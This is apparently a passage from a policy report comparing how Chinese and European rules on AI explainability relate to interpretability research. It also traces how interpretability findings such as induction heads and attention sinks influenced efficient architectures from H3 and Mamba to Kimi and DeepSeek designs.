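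A company could probably satisfy the article without doing mechanistic interpretability, although "main operating mechanisms" sounds close to it. A video platform could state that it ranks clips by how long a user is likely to watch them, which it estimates from viewing history. It would not have to examine the neural network that makes the estimate. Some companies must also file their algorithms and a security assessment with the Cyberspace Administration, so part of what they disclose goes to the state rather than to users.

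China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, contains the closest equivalent to the GDPR right. When an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision that a company made by automated means alone.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, used a different idea of explainability in its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024. The framework treats poor explainability as a risk in its own right. It argues that deep learning systems are so complex internally that people cannot easily predict their outputs, trace the cause of an error or decide who is responsible. It recommends clear explanations of a system's internal structure and reasoning as well as its outputs, and calls for research on explainability. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, keeps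 explainability among the risks of models and algorithms. Explaining a system's internal workings is much closer to what interpretability researchers do than giving users a notice is, but the framework is guidance and gives nobody access to a company's model.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which is binding, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research on basic theory and algorithms and to strengthening risk monitoring. These commitments could cover interpretability, though the article does not mention it and creates no right to an explanation.

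In China, as in the EU, the most specific provisions on a model's internals concern testing. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a 2023 Chinese standard, GB/T 42888, which is recommended rather than mandatory. It calls on service providers to test machine learning systems against attackers with anything from black-box access to full control of the model's internals. Like the European code, it provides for white-box testing to find weaknesses and does not require the results to explain anything to the public.

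### What the comparison of 44 documents found

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects that American and Chinese officials could usefully discuss. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, standards and company papers, and read them in the original languages. They labeled 430 passages by the risk or governance approach each discussed. Two of them then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled any differences by discussion. They called an overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to a different understanding or emphasis.

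"Limited user transparency" and poor reliability were the only two risks with strong overlap between the Chinese and American documents. Limited user transparency means that people lack information about what went into a decision or important details about the system they are dealing with. Overlap was only moderate for a separate category, "lack of interpretability and explainability", which covered systems whose mechanisms are opaque or whose outputs are hard to understand in context. The Chinese documents tended to present opacity as an inherent problem of AI, and the company SenseTime referred to an "interpretability risk". The American documents were more optimistic about governing it.

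Siddiqui and colleagues therefore found strong agreement on information for users, but did not find the same agreement on understanding models. Even on information for users, the two countries agree more about the problem than about the solution, since the overlap on information disclosure as an approach to governance was weak.

The American side of the comparison is also dated. Executive agencies and the White House supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump has since rescinded. On the Chinese side, the study left out the Personal Information Protection Law because that law is not specifically about AI, so the study may understate agreement about explaining individual decisions. The grades also depend on judgement, and Siddiqui and colleagues did not formally measure how consistently different readers applied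 the categories.

They propose talks about testing for dangerous capabilities, standards for reliability and robustness, labels for AI-generated content, and new approaches such as registering models. Interpretability is not among the proposed topics. They also warn that areas of common ground are not necessarily where dialogue would be most valuable.

### A refused loan

Suppose that a bank's AI system scores loan applications with the formula

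s = I − 2D − u

and refuses any application that scores below 1. Here I is the applicant's monthly income and D her monthly repayments on other debts, both in thousands of euros. The last term, u, is the output of an internal unit, which the system computes from everything else in the application. The applicant earns 3 and the bank's records show repayments of 0.5. For her u is 1.5, so her score is 3 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the bank refuses the loan.

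In the EU, Article 13 would give her no information directly, because the developer provides it to the bank. Article 86, once it clearly applies, would entitle her to know the main elements of the decision and the part the score played in it. Under the GDPR she can already ask which personal data were used in an automated decision and how they were used. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that even a score from an outside agency counts as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The bank might tell her that she would have received the loan if her repayments had been €250 a month instead of €500, since 3 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.

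In China, the Personal Information Protection Law lets a rejected loan applicant ask for an explanation and refuse a decision that the bank left entirely to an automated system. The rules on recommendation algorithms are more relevant if a lending app chose which loans to show her. They require the app's operator to publish how the algorithm works in general, which would not tell her why the bank rejected her.

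*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, says that an explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. An explanation could do that here if, for example, the applicant paid off her debts last year and the bank's records are out of date. She would have scored 1.5 with D = 0 and received the loan, and she can spot the error once she learns which figure the bank used. A researcher who studied only the model's internals would miss the mistake, because the model correctly calculated the score from the wrong figure.

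That researcher could learn more by adding −1.5 to the internal unit u, a simple form of steering. This brings u to zero and raises the score to 2, so the applicant would have received the loan without that unit's contribution. To find out what the unit responds to, the researcher looks at other applications for which u is high and finds that nearly all come from people who have recently moved from abroad. The form has no question about this, but the system has inferred it from other answers. The bank's explanation was true, since lower repayments would have been enough to get the loan, but it left out possible discrimination against many other applicants.

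An auditor who suspected this could test for it without white-box access, by comparing approval rates or changing details in applications and watching the score. Looking inside the model is most useful when nobody knows what to suspect. The result would still be hard to put in a letter to the applicant, because a researcher's name for the unit is only a hypothesis. The result could justify investigating the bank's system, but the applicant would also need to know which data the bank held about her and how to contest the refusal.

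### How much of a mandate the shared words provide

Official texts give scientists some support. A Chinese researcher can cite the governance framework to present interpretability as part of national policy, and an evaluator in Europe can cite the code when asking a company for activations. Because the Chinese testing standard and the European code both provide for work with a model's internals, researchers could reasonably propose a joint study of how to carry out such tests, using open-weight models. The code is already used to assess companies beyond its signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, against the code's provisions on outside evaluators.

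These provisions do not give permission to share research with a rival state. China's call for research on explainability does not authorise Chinese companies to open their models to foreigners, and the European code gives access to evaluators who have promised confidentiality. An American laboratory that signs the code accepts duties towards the EU, but the US government still decides what it may export and whom it may work with.

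The explainability duties on which governments agree most are also the safest to discuss, but a letter explaining a loan decision to the applicant would not help detect a model that deceives its developers. Research that might help detect such a model could also reveal things a state prefers to keep private, such as how a Chinese developer implements political content controls.

"Explainability" could therefore help start a dialogue and then cause misunderstanding, because it has two meanings, as "verification" does in the *Singapore Consensus*. One delegation might expect to compare notices to users while the other expected to exchange tools for reading activations, and both could point to an official text. Negotiators would do better to name the activity they mean. Existing law firmly supports explaining individual decisions and gives some support to white-box testing under a developer's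 control. Scientists would need a mandate from elsewhere to exchange general findings about how models compute, the activity over which the dispute about capability gains is sharpest.

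## Induction heads and the H3 and Hyena architectures

General findings about how models compute have already contributed to more efficient designs, and the most cited case began with safety research. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, described a mechanism that lets transformers continue patterns they have seen earlier in a text. By the end of that year, a group based mostly at Stanford University had used this mechanism to test and redesign an alternative to attention. Guest and Williams cite Hyena, a successor of that design. Discoveries of this kind are the subject of RAND's warning about efficiency.

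### How an induction head works

A transformer's attention module has several heads that work in parallel. Each head gives every token a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and copies the values of those that match best. An induction head continues a repeated pattern, so after A B … A, it predicts B. To do this, it relies on another head in an earlier layer.

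Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some sentences later, "Mrs" again. (For simplicity, treat each word as one token.)

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the list of the token after it. The list for "Dursley" now records that "Mrs" came just before.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head searches for a token that followed "Mrs", and its query matches the key of "Dursley".
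3. The induction head copies "Dursley" and so raises the probability that the model predicts it next.

The rule works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues could identify induction heads by giving models repeated sequences of random tokens. But acquiring induction heads made models worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, because the rule favours "Dursley", which had followed "Mrs" until then.

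Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's improvement at predicting a text as it reads more of it. They measured in-context learning as the difference between the model's loss (its average error) on the 50th token and on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads appeared in the same short period. A difference of 0.4 means that the probability the model gives the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.49. Neither change occurred in one-layer models, which lack the earlier layer that induction heads rely on.

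Two things that appear together need not be cause and effect, so the researchers also intervened. They changed the keys so that each one mixed in the key of the previous token:

new key_j = s × key_j + (1 − s) × key_(j−1)

Here s is a learned number between 0 and 1. This "smeared key" replaces the previous-token head, so an induction head no longer needs an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump in in-context learning, and deeper models showed it sooner. The researchers also switched off individual heads and found that nearly all in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads.

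For large models they had only correlations. They acknowledged that models might learn at that moment to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms. Later work has extended the causal evidence somewhat. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes switching off all induction heads in three models that were learning artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explained mathematically how the mechanism arises in a simplified two-layer transformer. It remains unclear how much of the in-context learning in the largest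 models comes from induction heads, but designers of new architectures needed only a small task that attention could do and that alternatives requiring less computation could not.

### Why attention is expensive

Attention compares every token with every other, so a text of n tokens requires about n² comparisons. A language model compares each token only with earlier ones, which halves the number, but doubling the length of the text still quadruples it. While generating text, the model also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in the key-value cache.

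A state space model keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it with each token. In its simplest form, with u for the input, x for the state and y for the output:

x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i

y_i = C x_i

If the state is a single number, with A = 0.5 and B = C = 1, the inputs 8, 0, 0 give the outputs 8, 4, 2. The first input still affects later outputs, but its effect halves at each step. Because A, B and C are the same at every step, each output is a sum of past inputs with fixed weights (here 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on). This operation is called a convolution, and the fast Fourier transform can compute it for a text of length n in roughly n log n operations.

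| Context length n | Attention: n² | State space model: n log₂ n | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 4,194,304 | 22,528 | 186 |
| 65,536 tokens | 4,294,967,296 | 1,048,576 | 4,096 |

When the text becomes 32 times longer, attention requires 1,024 times as much computation and the state space model about 47 times as much. These ratios are not speedups, because the formulas omit how long each step takes on a real chip and the computation in the rest of the model, which grows in proportion to the text's length in both designs.

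The fixed weights that make state space models computationally efficient also make them inflexible. The model in the example would lose information about "Dursley" at the same rate whether or not "Mrs" had come before it.

### H3 and the two test tasks

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tried to explain why state space models were worse at language than transformers. They used two artificial tasks, citing Olsson and colleagues' argument that the abilities these tasks require account for most in-context learning. In the induction task, a special marker appears somewhere in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" and has to answer "2".

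The table compares two-layer models on these tasks. The last column gives the perplexity of larger versions, with about 125 million weights, on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
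| Gated State Spaces, another | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier models lacked two abilities: remembering a token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens across the sequence. H3 supplies both. It computes a query Q, a key K and a value V for each token, as attention does, and combines them like this:

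output = Q × memory(shift(K) × V)

The shift and the memory are both state space models. The shift outputs what it received one step earlier, and the memory can hold information for the rest of the sequence. The two multiplications act as gates. For example, in the part of the layer that handles the key "a", K and Q could be 1 at every "a" and 0 elsewhere, V could be the digit at each position (0 for letters), and the memory could be a running total.

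| | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| shift(K) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| shift(K) × V | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| memory | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The shift lets only the token after "a" into memory, and Q retrieves it when "a" appears again. An induction head works in much the same way, but uses a previous-token head instead of the shift. Fu and colleagues write that research into the mechanisms of language models informed the design of H3 and the choice of tasks. In an appendix, they sketch how two attention layers would solve associative recall, "inspired by the construction" of Olsson and colleagues, and point out that the first layer approximates a shift.

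H3 performed almost as well as transformers on web text, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers did better than transformers, with a lower perplexity (19.6 against 20.6). The group trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

Two details of the results make interpretability's contribution look smaller. The tasks exposed a large gap but did not rank the older models correctly, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks but better on real text. And when the researchers gave Gated State Spaces two attention layers, it reached a perplexity of 19.8, only 0.2 behind the H3 hybrid. Once a model has a little attention, it seems to need H3's additions much less. The speed also did not come from the new layer alone. State space models had been slower than transformers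 in practice, despite scaling better in theory, because they used the chips inefficiently. Fu and colleagues fixed this with a new algorithm, FlashConv, which was not based on induction heads.

### Hyena's savings

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3. Hyena also alternates convolutions with gates, but it allows any number of rounds, and a small neural network generates the weights of each convolution. H3 is the special case with two rounds and weights from state space models. The team, which shared several members with the H3 group and also included Yoshua Bengio, extended the test tasks to counting, arithmetic and much longer sequences. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena was right 97.2% of the time and H3 0.6%. At a fixed sequence length, the designs ranked in the same order on the artificial tasks as on a large collection of real text.

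Hyena's best-known result is a 20% saving in training compute. With 355 million weights and 15 billion training tokens, a transformer took 4.77 × 10^19 arithmetic operations and Hyena took 3.93 × 10^19. That is a saving of about 18%, at almost the same perplexity (9.1 for the transformer and 9.2 for Hyena). In a comparison of smaller models, the operation counts were nearly equal, at 1.88 × 10^19 and 1.87 × 10^19. The saving comes entirely from avoiding comparisons between tokens, so it depends on how long the training texts are relative to the width of the model.

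Fewer operations did not always mean less time. Poli and colleagues trained at a context length of about 2,000 tokens, where a Hyena layer was only as fast as ordinary attention. It became faster than FlashAttention, a highly optimised version, somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. At 8,000 it was twice as fast, and at 64,000 it was 100 times as fast, though this was far below the ratio of 4,096 that the formulas give for that length. A developer in 2023 therefore had good reason to consider Hyena for a model meant to read whole books, but would have gained little from it when training on short texts.

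### The dispute over H3

Magdalena Wache saw these papers as the first real example of a danger that had seemed mostly theoretical to her. Her forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes the Hyena team as writing that their work "would not have been possible without" research on the mechanisms of transformers. She did not expect either paper to speed up AI much and thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art, but the general pattern worried her. She suggested learning from military research, where scientists share results without making them public. Yet she also thought that interpretability was probably crucial for safety and that secrecy would slow it badly, and she could not decide whether publishing was worth the risk.

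Lawrence Chan, who had written about the same question with Hobbhahn, partly because of the alarm over H3, replied that people had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but that as far as he knew none of these advances had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or persisted as models grew. He appealed to the "bitter lesson", the observation that structure researchers build into AI by hand tends to lose to simpler methods with more computing power. But he did not conclude that everything should be public. If advances of this kind rarely last, each failure is weak evidence about the next advance, and a single success could have a very large effect.

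Neel Nanda's case for openness depends less on what became of H3. He thought that interpretability was still reasonably far from being dangerous, that a thriving academic field would be extremely valuable, and that barriers to publication would badly damage it. He also thought it was good when people who work on capabilities switch to interpretability.

Another participant wanted interpretability research to concentrate on models' values. This participant pointed out that Anthropic had set out to understand transformers in general, and other people used the results to design architectures, while research aimed at a model's values had produced a form of steering that was useful for safety. A critic answered that broad research is more likely to help with problems nobody yet knows about. Both could be right, in which case broad research would be both the hardest to replace and the riskiest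 for rivals to share.

### From Mamba to Kimi K3

Chan's reply is possible to test, because several years of new architectures have followed. H3 and Hyena themselves soon lost ground. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, showed that both failed at selective copying, in which a model has to remember certain tokens scattered among irrelevant ones. H3 scored 57.0%, Hyena 30.1% and Mamba 99.8%. Mamba's main addition is selection, which lets the current token determine how the state changes. In the simplest case:

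h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t

Here h is the state, x is the input, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the token. If g is 0, the model ignores the token, and if g is 1, the token replaces the whole state. Because the weights now vary, the convolution shortcut no longer works, so Mamba updates its state with a specially written algorithm whose computation grows in proportion to n. Gu and Dao report that Mamba generates text five times as fast as a transformer, and that a version with about 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size.

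Mamba builds directly on H3. Tri Dao worked on both, and Mamba's basic block merges the H3 block with another standard component. Gu and Dao write that they built on intuition from selective copying and induction heads, and they describe induction heads as a task "from the mechanistic interpretability lens". Selective copying, however, comes from older research on memory in neural networks, and the formula above is the same as that of a classical gated recurrent network. H3 had passed the tests taken from interpretability, so those tests had not revealed the weakness that Mamba fixed.

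*Gated Delta Networks* (2024) continues this line by building on Mamba's successor, Mamba2, combining its ability to forget with the delta rule, a more careful way of writing to memory. In the H3 example, if "a 5" had followed "a 2", the running total for "a" would have become 7. Under the delta rule, the model first looks up the 2 stored for "a" and adds only the difference between it and the new 5, so the memory holds 5. The paper's conclusion claims an improvement over Mamba2 in "key-value association learning", the ability that associative recall measures, but does not mention interpretability.

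Chinese developers then took up Gated DeltaNet. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-Next uses it, and *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, extended it into Kimi Delta Attention. Each attention head in Gated DeltaNet forgets at a single rate, whereas Kimi Delta Attention has a separate rate for each row of the memory, as *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains. That report describes another model that adopted the design, with three such layers for every layer of full attention.

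A hybrid of this kind needs a growing key-value cache only in its full-attention layers, about a quarter of the total. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, who cut the cache by up to 75% and generated text up to six times as fast at a context of a million tokens. Their hybrid also beat full attention on every task they tested when both had the same training.

The design reached its largest scale in 2026 with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot released the weights in July. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* calls the model essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear and counts 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of full attention. K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps the 69 and replaces the other 24 with a sparser form of attention. GLM-5.3-Flash, another Chinese model, also uses Kimi Delta Attention. The exchange also runs in the other direction. Moonshot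 published its code, and *Complex KDA* (2026) studied how to make the design more expressive. That study had European Union funding and used public supercomputers in Italy, Germany and elsewhere.

Chan's reply therefore holds for H3 and Hyena as they stood in 2023, but not for the line of research they belong to. Wache's guess that this type of architecture would not become the state of the art also looks wrong now, unless she meant only models without any attention, which are still much rarer among the leading models. The successful designs are hybrids that keep some attention, as the best version of H3 did.

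### Inspiration and necessity

A finding inspires a design if the designers used it. It is necessary if, without it, they would have arrived at the design much later or not at all. The papers show that interpretability findings inspired H3, Hyena and Mamba. Interpretability influenced the Chinese hybrids at most indirectly. *Kimi Linear* doesn't mention the field in its abstract, and its introduction credits two innovations with making linear attention competitive. These are gating or decay, for which it cites Mamba2 among others, and the delta rule.

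According to hfviewer (2026), a site that analyses model architectures, Kimi Delta Attention includes short convolutions, which mix each token with the few before it. These may be a remnant of the original idea, since H3's shift does the same, as does the simplest form of the smeared key that Olsson and colleagues built for their experiment. But Gu and Dao describe H3's version as a standard local convolution, so engineers could have taken it from many sources.

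The evidence that interpretability research was necessary is weak even for H3. Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for associative recall, six years before the work on induction heads. They also drew on linear attention, a 2020 approximation of attention that needs less computation, and their gates resemble those of much older networks. Other researchers had already combined state space models with attention. Olsson and colleagues added a reason to believe that these small tasks mattered for real language, and a description of how attention solves them. That probably saved the designers some searching. The Hyena team generously wrote that their work would have been impossible without such research, but nobody has tested that claim.

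The architecture's contribution to today's performance is just as hard to estimate. Moonshot reports that K3 turns computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its previous generation. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* attributes this gain to architecture, training methods and data together. The architectural part includes changes unrelated to attention, and interpretability can account for only some fraction of the rest.

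For rival states, the route matters as much as the size of that fraction. More than four years and a series of published architecture papers separate Anthropic's paper from Kimi K3. To block this route by controlling interpretability, a government would have had to suppress the description of induction heads in March 2022, before anyone had built anything with it. Even then, the designers of H3 would still have had associative recall, linear attention and the same unexplained gap between state space models and transformers.

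## Attention sinks, efficiency gains and chip export controls

Induction heads influenced the leading models slowly and indirectly, if at all, but another discovery about attention influenced them much faster. In September 2023, researchers in the United States reported that language models put much of their attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. Within two years, OpenAI had built a remedy into its open-weight models, and a team at Alibaba had published a design that almost removes the effect. Because the discovery made some models cheaper to run, it is a good test of RAND's concern that such research helps Chinese developers who have trouble buying advanced chips.

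### Why heads attend to an uninformative token

From queries and keys, an attention head computes a score s for each token it can see. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

weight_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

An attention head's weights are always positive and add up to 1, so the head cannot ignore every token, even when none is relevant. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) argues that models learn to put the surplus weight on a token where it does little harm, which the paper calls an attention sink. The first tokens are easiest to use this way because every later token can attend to them.

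Suppose an attention head gives four tokens scores of 5, 0, 0 and 0. Since e^5 is about 148, the first token, the sink, gets 98% of the weight and the others get 0.7% each. If the sink adds almost nothing to the output, the head has almost no effect. If one of the other tokens is relevant and scores 8 instead of 0, it gets 95% of the weight and the sink's share falls to 5%.

Later work suggests that sinks are useful. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which attention blends tokens over successive layers until the differences between them fade. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that heads with a sink attend mostly to nearby tokens when they aren't attending to the sink. When they trained a model only on predictions at least 1,024 tokens into a text, their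 measure of how common sinks are fell from 46% to 13%. They concluded that a sink lets a head ignore distant text when that text doesn't help.

### Very large activations

Sinks usually occur with a few massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. For a short sentence, at most four of about 40,000 activations in a layer were massive. The largest had a value of about 2,000, or 10,000 times the median. The massive activations belonged to the first token and the first full stop or line break, and attention in later layers concentrated on the same tokens.

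When the researchers set these four activations to zero, average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69% to 37%. Accuracy did not change when they set the activations to their average values instead. The model's performance therefore depends on these activations, but they function as constants that contain almost no information about the text.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how such constants produce sinks. Before each attention module, the model rescales every token's list to a standard size. The list (1000, 1, −2, 0.5) becomes roughly (2, 0.002, −0.004, 0.001), and (1000, −3, 1, 2) becomes (2, −0.006, 0.002, 0.004). Two quite different tokens now have almost identical lists, so they have almost the same key in every text, and heads can learn queries that match that key.

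The order in which massive activations and sinks appear fits this account. According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), massive activations appear one or two layers before the sink in two older models and in the same layer in a Llama model, but never after it. Yet sinks can form without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues added a second rescaling after each block, which cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while sinks remained nearly as common.

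Developers save memory and time by storing numbers with fewer bits, but massive activations make this less accurate. If 255 equal steps must cover the range from −2,000 to 2,000, each step is about 16, and a typical activation of 0.2 rounds to zero.

### StreamingLLM and gpt-oss

Xiao and his co-authors found attention sinks while working on long conversations. A model's key-value cache grows with every token, so they tried keeping only the most recent part. With a Llama 2 model reading a book and a cache of 1,024 tokens, this raised perplexity to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, it was 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered more than their meaning.

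The four-token example shows why the model failed. Without the first token, the weights of the other three rise from 0.7% to 33% each, and the head adds a large amount of irrelevant information.

Their method, StreamingLLM, never deletes the first few tokens from the cache. It kept several models stable over 4 million tokens and generated text up to 22.2 times as fast as rebuilding the cache for every new token, the only alternative of acceptable quality. It does not reduce the cost of training, and the model still cannot use tokens dropped from the cache, but it was easy to adopt. *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, MIT HAN Lab's August 2025 account of the work, lists Intel, Hugging Face and NVIDIA among those that had added it to their software by January 2024.

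OpenAI changed the softmax itself. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head in its two open-weight models has a learned number, here called b, in the denominator:

weight_i = e^(s_i) / (e^b + e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

With b = 5 and three irrelevant tokens that score 0, each token gets 0.7% of the attention, or about 2% in total, so no token has to serve as a sink. An older proposal, "off-by-one" attention, amounts to fixing b at 0, which would still give each of these tokens 25%. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model that way and found that it still relied on its first tokens. Learning b adds very few parameters. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so it needs 2,304 values of b, compared with 117 billion weights in total.

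OpenAI's model card does not compare versions with and without the change, so it is unclear how much OpenAI gained. MIT HAN Lab writes that the card attributes the design to StreamingLLM, but in the card OpenAI only calls the design similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks. The lab also speculates that the change helped OpenAI store most of the model's weights in about 4 bits each. OpenAI's description of that format does not mention sinks.

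### Alibaba's gated attention

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave attention an explicit switch. The team came mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, with co-authors at Edinburgh, Stanford, MIT and Tsinghua. Their gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token:

new output = output × σ(xW)

Here x is the current token's list and W is a matrix of learned weights. When the gate is near 0, the head contributes almost nothing, regardless of which tokens it attends to.

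The team compared more than 30 variants. In a model with 15 billion weights, the best one lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 and slowed the model by less than 2%. A simpler version with one gate per head added 1.6 million weights and lowered perplexity to 5.792. Adding 400 million weights by enlarging the model in the usual way lowered it only to 5.964.

The best gate also cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, but results from the other variants suggest that the disappearance of the sink was not why the model improved.

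| Variant | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |
| Gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Separate gates for each head | 4.8% | 5.761 |

A gate that could not go below 0.5 left the sink almost intact but still achieved nearly half of the improvement. The shared gate achieved 85% of it with much of the sink in place. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to an effect unrelated to sinks, because the gate adds a non-linear step between two matrix multiplications that would otherwise be equivalent to one. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues at New York University tested this kind of gate, sinks nearly vanished but perplexity fell only from 10.1 to 10.0.

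Gating had larger benefits for training stability and long texts. Gated models trained stably at a learning rate that made ungated ones fail. After the team extended the context window of both kinds of model to 128,000 tokens, the gated one scored 58.8 on a test of long texts and the ungated one scored 31.7. The team suspects that models that depend on attention sinks adapt badly to this extension, but has no rigorous explanation.

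The team first compared gates by performance and turned to attention sinks only later, when it examined attention patterns to explain why the best-performing gate worked. Even so, Xiangming Gu of Google DeepMind, who has studied how sinks emerge, names Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss as models whose designs take sinks into account.

### DeepSeek's Engram

Interpretability is more prominent in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University. It starts from the idea that models waste several layers on recognising fixed phrases, and reproduces an example from earlier interpretability research that translated a model's activations into words at each layer. At the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales", the first layers represented only the country of Wales. Layers 4 and 5 represented an unspecified Princess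 of Wales, and Diana appeared only in layer 6.

Engram replaces some of this work with a table. For each sequence of two or three tokens, the model retrieves a stored list of numbers, and a gate determines how much of it to add. If the list doesn't fit the context, the gate moves towards 0. For a fair comparison with a model without the table, the team removed 17 of that model's 72 experts (blocks of weights, only a few of which are used for each token) and gave the table the same number of weights. Both models had 26.7 billion weights and did the same amount of computation per token. Engram raised the score on a test of general knowledge from 57.4 to 60.4 and on a test of reasoning from 50.9 to 55.9.

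Engram also needed 8% fewer training steps to reach the same loss as the ordinary model (46,000 instead of 50,000). On one measure of long texts, it matched the ordinary model's 50,000-step result after 41,000 steps, or 18% fewer, but its general loss was still slightly worse at that point.

The paper uses interpretability mainly to justify and analyse the design. The team ran training experiments to decide how many weights to give the table. They chose its position by trying every layer of a smaller model, where the second worked best, and by considering how long it takes to fetch entries from memory. They applied two interpretability tools only after the model was finished. LogitLens, which reads each layer's activations as if they came from the last layer, showed that Engram settled on its predictions in earlier layers than the ordinary model. A similarity measure showed that Engram's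 fifth layer resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the ordinary model. These results help explain why Engram works, but the team could have built it without them. Tables of short word sequences are also much older than interpretability research on language models.

The design spread within months. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion weights in Engram tables, and *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) studies such layers in that model and one from Qwen.

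### Interpretability or ordinary engineering

Potts would count much of this as interpretability. He says the study of outlier values and attention sinks has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". He accepts that such analysis is often ad hoc and relies on intuition, unlike the more structured methods the field is known for. He thinks some sceptics define the field too narrowly when they say that interpretability is only analysis and credit the improvements to others.

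One can object that this is ordinary engineering, since people who build machines have always looked inside them when they fail. MIT HAN Lab traces the discovery of sinks to "a practical engineering problem" during an internship at Meta, and the solution was to stop deleting four tokens. If every inspection of a failing network counts as interpretability, the field can take credit for most of the progress in AI, and the claim that interpretability improves models becomes almost impossible to refute.

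The objection works better against some of these cases than others. Xiao and his co-authors were doing interpretability by any reasonable definition when they looked at attention patterns, proposed an explanation for a failure and tested it by replacing tokens. Ranking 30 gates by perplexity is not interpretability, even if the researchers later explain the ranking by looking inside the models.

The purpose of the research also matters to a government deciding what scientists may share. StreamingLLM was not safety research, so its speedup is not a capability externality, and a ban on discussing safety-motivated interpretability with China would not have covered it. The case shows that knowing how a model works can reduce costs, but it is poor evidence that safety research does so by accident.

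### What a saving is worth in chips

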